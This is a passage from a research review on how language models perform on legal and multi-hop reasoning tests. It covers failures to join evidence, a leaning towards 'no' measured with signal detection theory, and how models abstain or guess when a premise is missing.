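Only the last group clearly resembles a failure to join sources. In the largest group, as in the film example, the model made every connection and then stated the wrong result. Nagl and colleagues saw the same inconsistency in systems answering German legal questions, which sometimes gave the wrong "yes" or "no" after an analysis that looked sound.

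The gap also leaves out some failures to join sources. The fragmented tenancy answer, for example, states that the tenant did not make a protected report. The supplied provisions contradict this, so an annotator would mark the step as unsound, and the answer would not count toward the gap. The 27% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many wrong answers came from a failure to connect the evidence.

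The study is more conclusive about how to detect such answers. Chu and colleagues tested three automatic checkers that compare a model's claims with the evidence, set to wrongly flag at most 5% of reliable answers. The best checker caught only 11% of the answers with a gap. A judge model that checked only whether the steps established the final answer caught 43%, and another that checked whether the steps addressed the question caught 42%.

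Training can make the gap more common even as accuracy improves. Ordinary training on correct answers raised average accuracy from about 80% to 88%, but the share of answers with a gap roughly doubled, from 5.4% to more than 10%. Chu and colleagues then trained the models on paired examples in which a change to the evidence, the question or the steps has to change what follows. Accuracy reached 92.8%, and the share of answers with a gap fell to 6.2%, still slightly above the original 5.4%.

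### Too many steps

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) found that six reasoning models took too many steps more often than too few, which suggests that skipping links is not their main failure. The models were DeepSeek-R1, four smaller models trained to imitate it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions came from the same three collections that Chu and colleagues used. Annotators examined 1,080 answers, counted a hop each time the model turned to a new document, and compared the total with the number of hops the question required.

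The most common error was taking too many hops. Irrelevant hops did more damage before or between the necessary ones than after them. The annotators also marked an answer as "overthinking" if it included unnecessary details or kept rechecking the same point. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three collections, the share of answers marked this way ranged from 37% for Claude to 62% for the smallest Qwen model.

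Some of the extra searching may have been reasonable, since a model that finds no clear answer in the documents has good reason to keep looking. Yadav and colleagues removed questions whose answer was missing from the documents, but Chu and colleagues applied a stricter check and rejected more than half of their MuSiQue sample.

A model can take extra hops and still produce a fragmented analysis. Yadav and colleagues saw fragmentation even in DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, which sometimes took the right number of hops but failed to link the evidence. They do not report how often this happened.

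Models generally strayed from the required path more often as the number of hops increased. The imitation model based on Llama 8B followed the path exactly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. Claude was steadier, although it took irrelevant early hops on 45% of four-hop questions. The four-hop results may come from as few as 11 questions, since one out of 11 is 9% and five out of 11 is 45%.

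The form of a question could matter more than the number of documents it requires. The six models followed the required path on 94% to 100% of questions such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country, which require four documents. Another type asks who someone's grandchild is, and requires only two documents, one naming the person's child and the other naming that child's child. The best two models followed the required path on 50% to 55% of these questions, and the smallest Qwen model on 10%.

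The film question specifies what to look up, but the grandchild question doesn't mention the intermediate person. Many legal questions are like the grandchild question, including the tenancy question, which doesn't mention enforcement bodies.

### Which results isolate a failure to join sources

A result isolates a failure to join sources if the model had every source it needed, got each part right and still reached the wrong conclusion. The studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

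| Study | Did the model have every source? | Did anyone check the parts? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Not necessarily; it had to find them | Not separately by question type | Questions that reconcile authorities are harder to answer completely |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | No | Small models do poorly on linked clauses before training |
| Yadav and colleagues, by number of hops | Yes | Yes, hop by hop | Some models stray from the path more often on longer questions |
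| Astaraki and colleagues, paragraphs supplied | Usually | No | Models fail to use some of the evidence they have |
| Chu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, step by step | Sound steps can precede a wrong answer, often for reasons other than a missed link |
| Yu and colleagues, answers citing all five rules | Yes | Yes, rule by rule | Between 9% and 34% of these answers fail to join rules that the model applied correctly |

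The first three results show mainly that some questions are harder than others. The last three come closer to isolating the failure to join sub-answers, but none of those studies asked the model each sub-question separately, which Alazraki and colleagues did with everyday problems. Among the legal studies, LEGIT and the trade secret study by Zhang and colleagues check intermediate conclusions, but neither fully separates failures to join those conclusions from mistakes in the conclusions themselves.

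There is even less evidence for reasoning models. Chu and colleagues did not use reasoning modes, and Yu and colleagues switched them off where they could. The chemistry study is the only one of the last three to test reasoning models in their normal mode. It shows that they fail to use some of the evidence they receive, but not whether they would have answered each hop correctly on its own.

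## Measuring a leaning towards "no"

Many legal tests accept only "yes" or "no" and report accuracy. A model can do well on such a test and still answer "no" to most questions that the supplied text leaves open. The following invented test has 100 questions with each of the three correct answers:

| Correct answer | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" | Model says "cannot be decided" |
|---|---|---|---|
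| Yes | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| No | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Cannot be decided | 10 | 70 | 20 |

The model answers 165 of the first 200 questions correctly, an accuracy of 82.5%. A two-label test would include only these questions. But the model answers "no" to 70% of the undecidable questions, and its accuracy over all 300 is only 61.7%. Of its 195 "no" answers, 95 are correct.

Some labelling schemes reward a default "no". If "no" also covers "not established", as it does in one description of COLIEE's Task 4, the 70 default "no" answers become correct and the 20 abstentions become errors. The model then scores 78.3%, and it would score 85% if it answered "no" instead of abstaining.

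### Sensitivity and criterion

In the first 200 questions, the model gives 30 wrong "no" answers and only five wrong "yes" answers, which suggests a leaning towards "no". Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, expresses this imbalance as a number. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory places the evidence for "yes" on a scale and assumes that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold.

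Sensitivity, written d', is the distance on that scale between the questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A positive c means that the model demands more evidence for "yes" than a neutral judge would. Both come from the hit rate H (the share of yes-questions answered "yes") and the false-alarm rate F (the share of no-questions answered "yes"):

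d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Here H is 0.70 and F is 0.05, so z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −1.645:

d' = 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17

c = −½ (0.524 − 1.645) = 0.56

The model separates the two groups well but leans towards "no". A model with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion would get about 86% right, so this leaning lowers accuracy by less than four points. A model with the opposite leaning, that gave 95 correct "yes" answers and 70 correct "no" answers, would have the same accuracy and sensitivity but a criterion of −0.56.

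Dong and colleagues tested whether models could judge when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar scores, 65% and 64%, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

With 100 questions per label, the 95% interval for c runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. If a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) avoids this with the usual log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each number of questions. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread in both groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports unequal spread in every model tested, so small differences in c mean little.

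A positive c alone does not show that a model treats anything unstated as false. If the undecidable questions lay at the midpoint, a model with a criterion of 0.56 and no way to abstain would answer "no" to 71% of them. This is close to the 70% in the table, so a general leaning towards "no" could explain the whole figure.

Fragmented analysis can also raise the criterion c, because a missed link is more likely to turn a correct "yes" into a "no" than the reverse. The criterion therefore depends on how hard each group of questions is. Dong and colleagues warn against comparing it across tests for a similar reason, and the criterion they measured on their own questions was almost unrelated to the criterion on three of four other tests. A tester has to measure it on the kind of legal questions the model will face.

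### When an absence justifies a "no"

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for questions about whether something appears in a record. If the record does not mention it, "no" is justified only when the record is complete and its scope covers the whole question. Otherwise the answer is unknown.

Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. The answer is "no" if the official index of all papers contains no such title, but unknown if the only evidence is the top 20 search results or a complete index of the main track. Similarly, a complete list of enforcement bodies for commercial tenancies would not settle whether the City Housing Board enforces the rules for residential tenancies.

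Min and colleagues built 2,500 matched pairs from invented records in five fields, including legal and policy rules. Both members of a pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in how they describe the record. In one pair, the same three paper titles come from either "the master index" or "the highlights digest" of a conference. Every pair includes a complete record. The other record is partial in half the pairs and complete for the wrong scope in the rest.

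The team reports two error rates. The over-closure rate is the share of questions whose correct answer is "unknown" that a model answers "no". The under-closure rate is the share of questions with a justified "no" that it answers "unknown". A model that always said "no" would have an over-closure rate of 100% and an under-closure rate of 0%.

Each cell below gives over-closure, then under-closure:

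| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if uncertain | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second check | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Structured report on scope and coverage | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
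| Structured report, with reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

Without the rule, all three models leaned towards "no" more often than away from it. Min and colleagues conclude that prompting often trades one kind of error for the other. Sensitivity, calculated from their figures, shows which prompts did only that. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if uncertain, or to check its answer, mainly moved its criterion and slightly lowered its sensitivity, from 1.7 with the rule alone to 1.6 and 1.5 respectively. Step-by-step reasoning raised sensitivity by about 0.6 in all three models.

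Reasoning helped little in the hardest cases, where a model had to infer from a name such as "highlights digest" that the record was partial. Under the four prompts in the paper's main analysis, the models were right 82% to 100% of the time about the complete record and 0% to 28% of the time about the partial one.

In the structured report, the model states the scope of the question, the coverage of the record and its final judgment, and a script finds the first wrong entry. The coverage of the record was the first error in 50% of Qwen's 858 wrong reports, 45% of Haiku's 606 and 72% of Gemma's 1,438. The final judgment was the first error in 26%, 31% and 1%, respectively. So the models misdescribed the record more often than they drew the wrong conclusion from a correct description, at least in what they wrote down.

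On real conference proceedings, the same prompt could bias two models in opposite directions. When the prompt stated the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even with the complete index, while Gemma answered "no" almost every time, even with only some of the titles.

These questions are simpler than most legal ones because none has the answer "yes", each needs only one lookup, and the prompt asks directly whether the absence justifies a negative answer. But the two labels are "certified negative" and "unknown", so a preference for the word "no" cannot explain the over-closure.

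### Reverse the question

A model may prefer the word "no" in an ordinary yes/no test. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes. Five non-reasoning models answered questions on legal texts in English, German and Polish, in several wordings. In one wording, the models chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". In another, they said whether the first option was correct, and in a third, whether they disagreed that it was.

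Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whatever "no" signifies, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The English counts, out of 3,394 questions, are:

| Model | Chose the second option | "No" to the plain question | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "no" over both yes/no wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,390 | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 734 | 42% |
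| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 1,605 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,476 | 53% |

Braun compares both "no" columns with the first column of counts. This is right for the plain question, where "no" rises in all five models. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means choosing the first option, so those answers should be compared with how often the models chose that option. By that comparison, "no" falls in all five.

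The last column avoids the problem because a consistent model answers "no" to exactly one of the two opposite questions, so its share of "no" answers should be 50%. Only GPT-4o exceeds that, and the other four lean towards "yes". A tendency to reject the first option would explain the counts at least as well as a preference for the word "no". The models may also have favoured whichever option came first in the two-option wording, or misread the double negative. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction of the leaning depends on the model.

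In the tenancy example without regulation 4, reversing the question separates two explanations that otherwise look the same:

| What the model does | Does section 10 bar the notice? | Does section 10 allow the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the word "no" | No | No |
| Treats the unstated rule as false | No | Yes |
| Notices the gap | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided |

Dong and colleagues use the same idea to split the criterion, c, into two parts. Suppose c is 0.56 for the ordinary wording and 0.20 for the reversed one, after the tester recodes the reversed answers so that both values measure reluctance to find the notice barred. Half the sum, 0.38, is the reluctance that remains when the wording changes, and half the difference, 0.18, is the leaning towards the word "no". Of the 16 models they tested, four were cautious almost entirely because of this leaning, while the other twelve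 were still cautious after it was removed.

Another check is to replace "yes" and "no" with other labels. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) asked four non-reasoning models the same questions in yes/no form and as a choice between two statements. Where a model lacked the relevant knowledge, its leaning towards "no" was stronger in the yes/no form in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

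When the team allowed the answer "Unanswerable" on these yes/no questions, all four models switched a larger share of their "no" answers than of their "yes" answers to it. Many of the "no" answers had apparently meant "I don't know". However, the models here lacked a fact they had not learned, rather than a premise missing from a statute they were given.

Reversing a yes/no question can also miss a leaning, because a pull towards affirming what the question proposes can cancel a pull towards the word "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, reversal had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning (−0.08). But when Huang used the letters A and B as answers and balanced their meaning and order, the model clearly leaned towards affirming what the question proposed (+0.42).

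Huang instead lets the model state its decision in its own words and has a second model classify it. Classifying models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the responses.

### Compare the score with constant answers

LaborBench, introduced by Hariri and Ho (2025) in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, shows why a tester should compare a system's score with the score from giving the same answer to every question. Its questions come from a comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, and lawyers at the US Department of Labor update that comparison each year. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 of LaborBench's yes/no questions to test two commercial research tools and STARA, which some of them had helped to develop.

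Their introduction reports that always answering "yes" gets an F1 score of 73%, higher than Westlaw AI (64%) or Lexis+ AI (41%). F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the system gets right. It ignores correct "no" answers, so it favours a system that leans towards "yes".

The same paper's results table, however, gives the always-"yes" baseline an F1 of 67% and an accuracy of 50%. Neither version fits the tools' results. Half of Westlaw AI's "yes" answers were right, so it had as many right "yes" answers as wrong ones, and its accuracy of 58% must equal the share of questions whose correct answer is "no". The figures for the other two systems imply nearly the same share. If the correct answer is "yes" for the other 42%, always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 59%, and always answering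 "no" would match Westlaw AI's accuracy.

That share also makes it possible to estimate each system's sensitivity and criterion:

| System | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 62% | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 19% | 2.0 | −0.1 |

Both commercial tools are poor at distinguishing questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". Lexis+ AI leans towards "no", and the other tool leans towards "yes". Lexis+ AI's leaning may come from its search, since a tool that finds no provision has little basis for answering "yes".

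A leaning towards "no" can also come from the instructions. In one of Hariri and Ho's experiments, the prompt told models to infer "False" if none of the retrieved provisions seemed relevant. When a model found none relevant, recall was 12%, so it missed 88% of the questions whose answer was "yes". In some of these cases, the search had probably missed the right provision, and the prompt led the model to answer "no" anyway.

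The reference labels can also contain default "no" answers. The labels marked 181 of STARA's "yes" answers as wrong, but a manual check found that 135 of these were right and that the Department's lawyers had missed the provision. Correcting the labels raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not check the commercial tools' errors as fully, so this figure is not comparable with the tools' accuracy.

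Unlike accuracy and F1, H and F do not depend on the balance of labels, because each is calculated from questions that share the same correct answer. This makes c safer to compare when the balance varies. But the prompt can still suggest a balance to the model, and worked examples with mostly "no" answers can make later "no" answers more likely. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and most of the models with assistant training reacted to a stated frequency more strongly than it justified. A tester should therefore balance any worked examples and leave the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers out of the prompt.

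### Repeat the runs

A model can give different answers when asked the same question again. Asking each question five times, in separate conversations, distinguishes a model with a stable default, which always says "no" to an undecidable question, from one that says "no" three times out of five and may be guessing. An average over all the questions would not show this difference unless the tester also reports how many questions received mixed answers.

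Running the same questions repeatedly does not replace testing more questions. Huang made 1.35 million calls but based the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, because repeating a dilemma does not show how the model would treat a new one. When a question has matched versions, the tester should treat each set of versions as a single unit, as Min and colleagues did with their pairs.

Testers should also vary how they submit the question between runs. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all the states and once for three states at a time. Twelve answers changed, eight of them from "no" to "yes", and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

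## What models do when a premise is missing

Studies seem to disagree about how reasoning models handle missing information. In some, the models answer questions that the text does not give enough information to answer. In others, the models doubt too much or report a gap where there is none. Some of the clearest results are not about law, and some of the legal studies do not compare reasoning models with ordinary ones.

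### Answering questions that have no answer

The best comparison of reasoning and ordinary models comes from outside law. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer definitely. A typical problem would be working out how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without knowing the dog's weight. The team created some of the questions by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

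One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained less often when they should have, by 24% on average. This drop occurred even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

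The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their traces but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training causes this by rewarding definite correct answers. Results from Tülu 3, an open family of models with a published version for each training stage, give this explanation some support. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages, then fell after the last one, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

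Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, used matched versions of the same problems. They removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and checked by hand that nobody could still solve them:

| Model | Type | Abstained when a number was missing | Average tokens, number missing | Average tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
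| Gemini 1.5 | Ordinary | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing, yet abstained on only a sixth of those problems. The reasoning models often noticed the gap early but kept reconsidering instead of committing to that judgment. However, o1 abstained as often as the best non-reasoning model in the table, so reasoning training does not always make models less likely to abstain.

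Models handled obvious gaps much better. DeepSeek-R1 abstained 84% of the time when the question had nothing to do with the story, such as a question about pencils after a story about cookies. A missing legal definition is more like the missing number, because the rest of the text still fits the question.

Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025. A model that answers one of the mathematics problems instead of abstaining gives a number, so these results show that models abstain too rarely but can't show whether they lean towards "no".

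### Legal questions with a gap

*InsufficiencyBench* tests the same ability on US law. It has 58 complete queries and 144 variants that leave out something the legal outcome depends on. Practising attorneys annotated the queries, which cover 24 jurisdictions. Across ten frontier models, the median recall was 0.44, so a typical model identified fewer than half of the missing elements. The best F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, was 0.46.

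Some responses hedged whether or not a premise was missing, while others assumed the missing fact without saying so and answered. No model both pointed out the gaps in incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly. Models that hedged either way would have scored well on a test with only incomplete queries.

When questions about Chinese civil law left out essential details, models answered anyway much more often than they pointed out the gap. *LexPilot* (2026) gave three models consultations from laypeople that lacked details essential to the outcome. The models told the user that information was missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. They predicted a verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3% of cases, and in another 19.7% to 32.0% they gave generic advice without discussing what the missing details would change. *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates consultations over several turns, found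 that models may also accept a client's one-sided story or legal misunderstanding and build a professional-sounding conclusion on it.

These results describe how models behave, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026), in *CALRK-Bench*, come closer. They gave models a question from a Korean legal consultation with all the provisions needed to answer it, only some of them, or only related provisions that don't answer it. The model then chose among four options. Three named a further provision, and the fourth said that no additional legal reference was needed. The table shows how often each model chose correctly:

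| Model | All provisions supplied | Some supplied | Only related ones supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100.0% | 63.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 87.8% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

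With more reasoning, GPT-5 and Qwen became worse at finding what was missing from a partial set of provisions but better at recognising a complete set. Gemini hardly changed. Jung and colleagues suggest that the decline on partial sets occurs because the models rely on remembered law and reach a conclusion too early. However, the ordinary version of Qwen asked for another provision in two-thirds of the cases that needed none, so part of its success on partial sets came from a habit of asking for more. Reasoning largely removed that habit and lowered Qwen's score on partial sets by about ten points. This drop looks more like a change in how readily Qwen asks for another provision than a lost ability to identify what is missing.

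The differences of a few points are unreliable because all 279 questions come from only 22 consultations. GPT-5 and Gemini ran this task only at their two lowest reasoning settings. A wrong answer on a partial set can mean that the model detected that a premise was missing but named the wrong provision.

To test the memory explanation, the team added unrelated Chinese legal questions and answers to the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy on partial sets rose by up to 4.4% at low reasoning effort, while adding random characters made almost no difference. This result fits the explanation if the extra legal text made the model rely less on memory, but the effect is small and did not appear at minimal reasoning effort.

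### A statute without the case that limits it

A lawyer's search may find the statute but miss the court decision that overrides it. *Judgement Day* (Murugapandian, 2026) simulated this with 239 questions from LegalBench. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question both without legal text and with text from a search system designed to return the statute but leave out the controlling case. They did this under three different instructions on how to interpret law, giving 4,302 answers in total.

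Overall accuracy fell from 87% without any legal text to 78% with the incomplete text. Nearly all of the drop came from 94 questions on hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Accuracy on these fell from 77% to 56%. It fell by two points on 50 questions about a court's jurisdiction over a defendant. On 95 trademark questions, where no overriding rule exists, it did not change. (*Reasoning Over Recall* (2026), Murugapandian's short summary of the experiment, reports a decline on all three tasks, which conflicts with the trademark figure.)

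For hearsay, the search system supplied the Federal Rules of Evidence and withheld *Crawford v. Washington*. Rule 803 allows courts to admit some hearsay, such as a remark made in the excitement of an event. Under *Crawford*, a criminal defendant's Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses bars "testimonial" statements even if the rule would admit them. Murugapandian's explanation is that the models had learned *Crawford* in training and applied it when they were given no text, but followed Rule 803 when the search system supplied it.

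The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because no condition supplied both the rules and *Crawford*. Any additional text might have caused the drop. *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* (2026) describes the hearsay task as deciding whether evidence is admissible, but the LegalBench task is to decide whether the evidence is hearsay, which *Crawford* does not settle. A model given the exceptions in Rule 803 might have judged admissibility when the reference label was about the definition of hearsay. Murugapandian manually checked 25 hearsay failures and classed 40% as cases where the retrieved text was not relevant enough, which also points to distraction.

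Murugapandian ran no statistical tests. A 21-point drop on 94 questions is still unlikely to be due to chance, but a two-point difference on 50 questions is only one question.

### Doubt about facts and wording

Models mostly doubted too little in the studies so far, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContextLens* that reasoning models doubt too much. They tested models on 628 descriptions of events under the GDPR and 600 under the EU AI Act. In their method, the model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each GDPR provision, or fills in a questionnaire on the AI Act that usually offers "none of the above" as an answer. A program, not the model, then combines the answers into a verdict.

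On the GDPR cases, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash marked an average of 7.48 out of 32 factors as unknown, while GPT-4o-mini marked 5.22 and a small Llama model marked 4.93. Li and colleagues conclude from this that reasoning models are too conservative. But they counted unknown factors for only one reasoning model, and on the AI Act the difference was small (5.73 compared with 5.50 and 5.22).

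Gemini's extra unknowns may also be real gaps. Two graduate students with legal training reviewed a sample and agreed perfectly with all three models on the GDPR. The models agreed only weakly with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21), so the reviewers may have accepted any plausible answer. Either way, the review is not evidence that Gemini's extra unknowns were mistaken.

The accuracy results support the claim more strongly. On the GDPR cases, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.4% when asked directly for a verdict and 80.9% with the provision-by-provision method. Gemini fell from 92.0% to 83.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 92.2% to 89.3%. A model that always answered "prohibited" would score 76.1%. But on the AI Act cases, all three models improved with the method.

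One cause of the lower GDPR scores is a rule in the program. If it finds no confirmed ground for permitting an event, it returns "prohibited", even when the model was only unsure, because Li and colleagues consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm. When they recalculated the scores without the cases in which the model had found no basis for either verdict, DeepSeek-R1's score rose only to 83.2%. The percentages imply that those cases account for about 19 of its 120 errors and 17 of Gemini's 106, so most of the errors have some other cause.

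Two published examples show what else can go wrong. In the first, Microsoft told its users about an updated privacy policy, and the reference label is "permitted". Gemini was "not sure" whether a contract made the processing necessary. But it answered "no" on whether a legal obligation did, because the description "does not indicate" one. The prompt had told it to answer "not sure" when the description was silent, so this is a default "no" in the strict sense, and it appears right beside a correct abstention. (Li and colleagues concede that the label itself may be wrong.)

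In a second, contrasting example, a doctor's website has no privacy policy, and the label is "prohibited". DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the description didn't specify what data the site processed or why. It then answered "yes" to the question about a contract, based on the possibility that the doctor might need the data to arrange appointments. Li and colleagues present this as excessive hesitation, but the model ultimately filled the gap with a guess.

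Models can also doubt what a text means when nothing is missing from it. Wardas (2026), in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, tested how well models classify clauses in German employment contracts as lawful or unlawful. The non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 had the highest macro-averaged F1, at 0.60, significantly above the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More reasoning effort made performance worse. Wardas attributes the decline to models reading ambiguous terms too critically, rather than to poor legal understanding or a failure to follow instructions.

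A model that reads too critically would presumably judge valid clauses invalid. If the question were "Is this clause valid?", these errors would look like a leaning towards "no". They would come from disputed wording rather than a missing premise, so telling the model that it may abstain when the text is incomplete would not address them.

Wardas's result does not generalise to all legal tasks, since other studies found mixed effects from reasoning. On Nagl and colleagues' 531 short questions about German law, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B averaged 67.3 points out of 100 and the ordinary version 63.3. *ContractEval* (2025) asked models to find risky clauses in commercial contracts. Switching on the reasoning mode lowered the F1 score of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, possibly because the models included irrelevant clauses.

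### Reporting a gap that does not exist

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests eight reasoning models on problems where a program can check every step. Prolog is a programming language for facts and if-then rules. In one example, an employee may use a computer system if they have approval and training. Approval depends on whether someone has verified the employee, which depends on a background check, which depends on a confirmed identity.

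The models had to answer 1 if they could prove a statement from a set of such rules and facts, and 0 if not. The 2,400 problems had depths of up to 22, where depth is the length of the longest chain of rules. At every depth, half the statements were provable. For the other half, the team altered one fact so that the proof failed.

All the models did well on short proofs, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best on the longer proofs but still scored only 67% at depth 20. As the proofs got longer, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.5 increasingly answered "unprovable". The two Qwen3.5 models failed by running out of tokens before they reached an answer.

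At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly reported an unsupported condition for 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly answered "unprovable" for 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its answer was "no" about equally often in both groups, so it gave almost no information about whether a statement was provable.

Many of the correct answers were right by accident. DeepSeek identified the fact the team had altered in only 11% of its traces for those 91 statements. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable, but it identified the altered fact in its reasoning summaries for only 34 of them. For another 21, it gave the wrong reason, citing a fact that it could have proved.

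The prompt made "0" the correct response to anything unproved, so the closed-world reading was part of the task. The models erred by overlooking premises that were in the text. In a legal test, the same error could look like a missing premise when the model had actually failed to connect one it was given.

These proofs also need many more rules and facts than their depth suggests. At depth 10, the median problem contains 95 rules and 268 facts, and a proof needs every rule and about half of the facts. Overlooking one of these is enough to make a model wrongly answer "unprovable". Four open models averaged 97.8% at depth 4 but 69.8% at depth 10.

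The length of the text also contributes to this. In a second experiment with those four models, the team kept the text at about 2,600 tokens and changed only the depth of the proof. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. In the original experiment, the models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 with a text of 133 tokens. A model may therefore miss even a directly stated fact if the surrounding text is long.

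### A score below chance

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MASLegalBench*, report results that at first look like excessive abstention. The test has 950 questions from 15 decisions by the UK's data protection regulator. Of these, 647 are yes-or-no questions and 303 have four options. Several model-based agents collect facts, rules and other material, then a search selects passages and a final model answers from them.

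In one setting, the final model DeepSeek-v3.1 received a single passage about the legal roles of the parties. It answered 24.00% of the questions correctly, while guessing would score 42.03%. Jing and colleagues point out that the model often refused to answer because it lacked information. Its refusal rate in this setting was 22.32%:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 228 | 24.0% |
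| Refused | 212 | 22.3% |
| Wrong | 510 | 53.7% |

Refusals don't explain DeepSeek's score, because it got only 31% of the 738 questions it answered right. Random guessing would get about 40% of those questions right, even if every refusal had been on a yes/no question. The model did worse than chance, so its errors must have some systematic cause.

A default "no" could be that cause. The questions come from findings in decisions that imposed penalties, so "yes, this was a violation" may often be the correct answer. For example, one question is whether the charity Birthlink broke the GDPR by failing to report a data breach within 72 hours. A passage stating only that Birthlink controlled the data would not be enough to answer it. The prompt required the model to rely on the passage and choose from the listed answers, which did not include "cannot be decided". A model that assumes there was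 no delay because the passage doesn't mention one would answer "no", but the label is "yes".

The numbers are consistent with this explanation. Suppose the refusals were spread evenly, and the model guessed on the four-option questions and answered "no" to every remaining yes/no question. It would score 24% if about two-thirds of those yes/no questions were labeled "yes".

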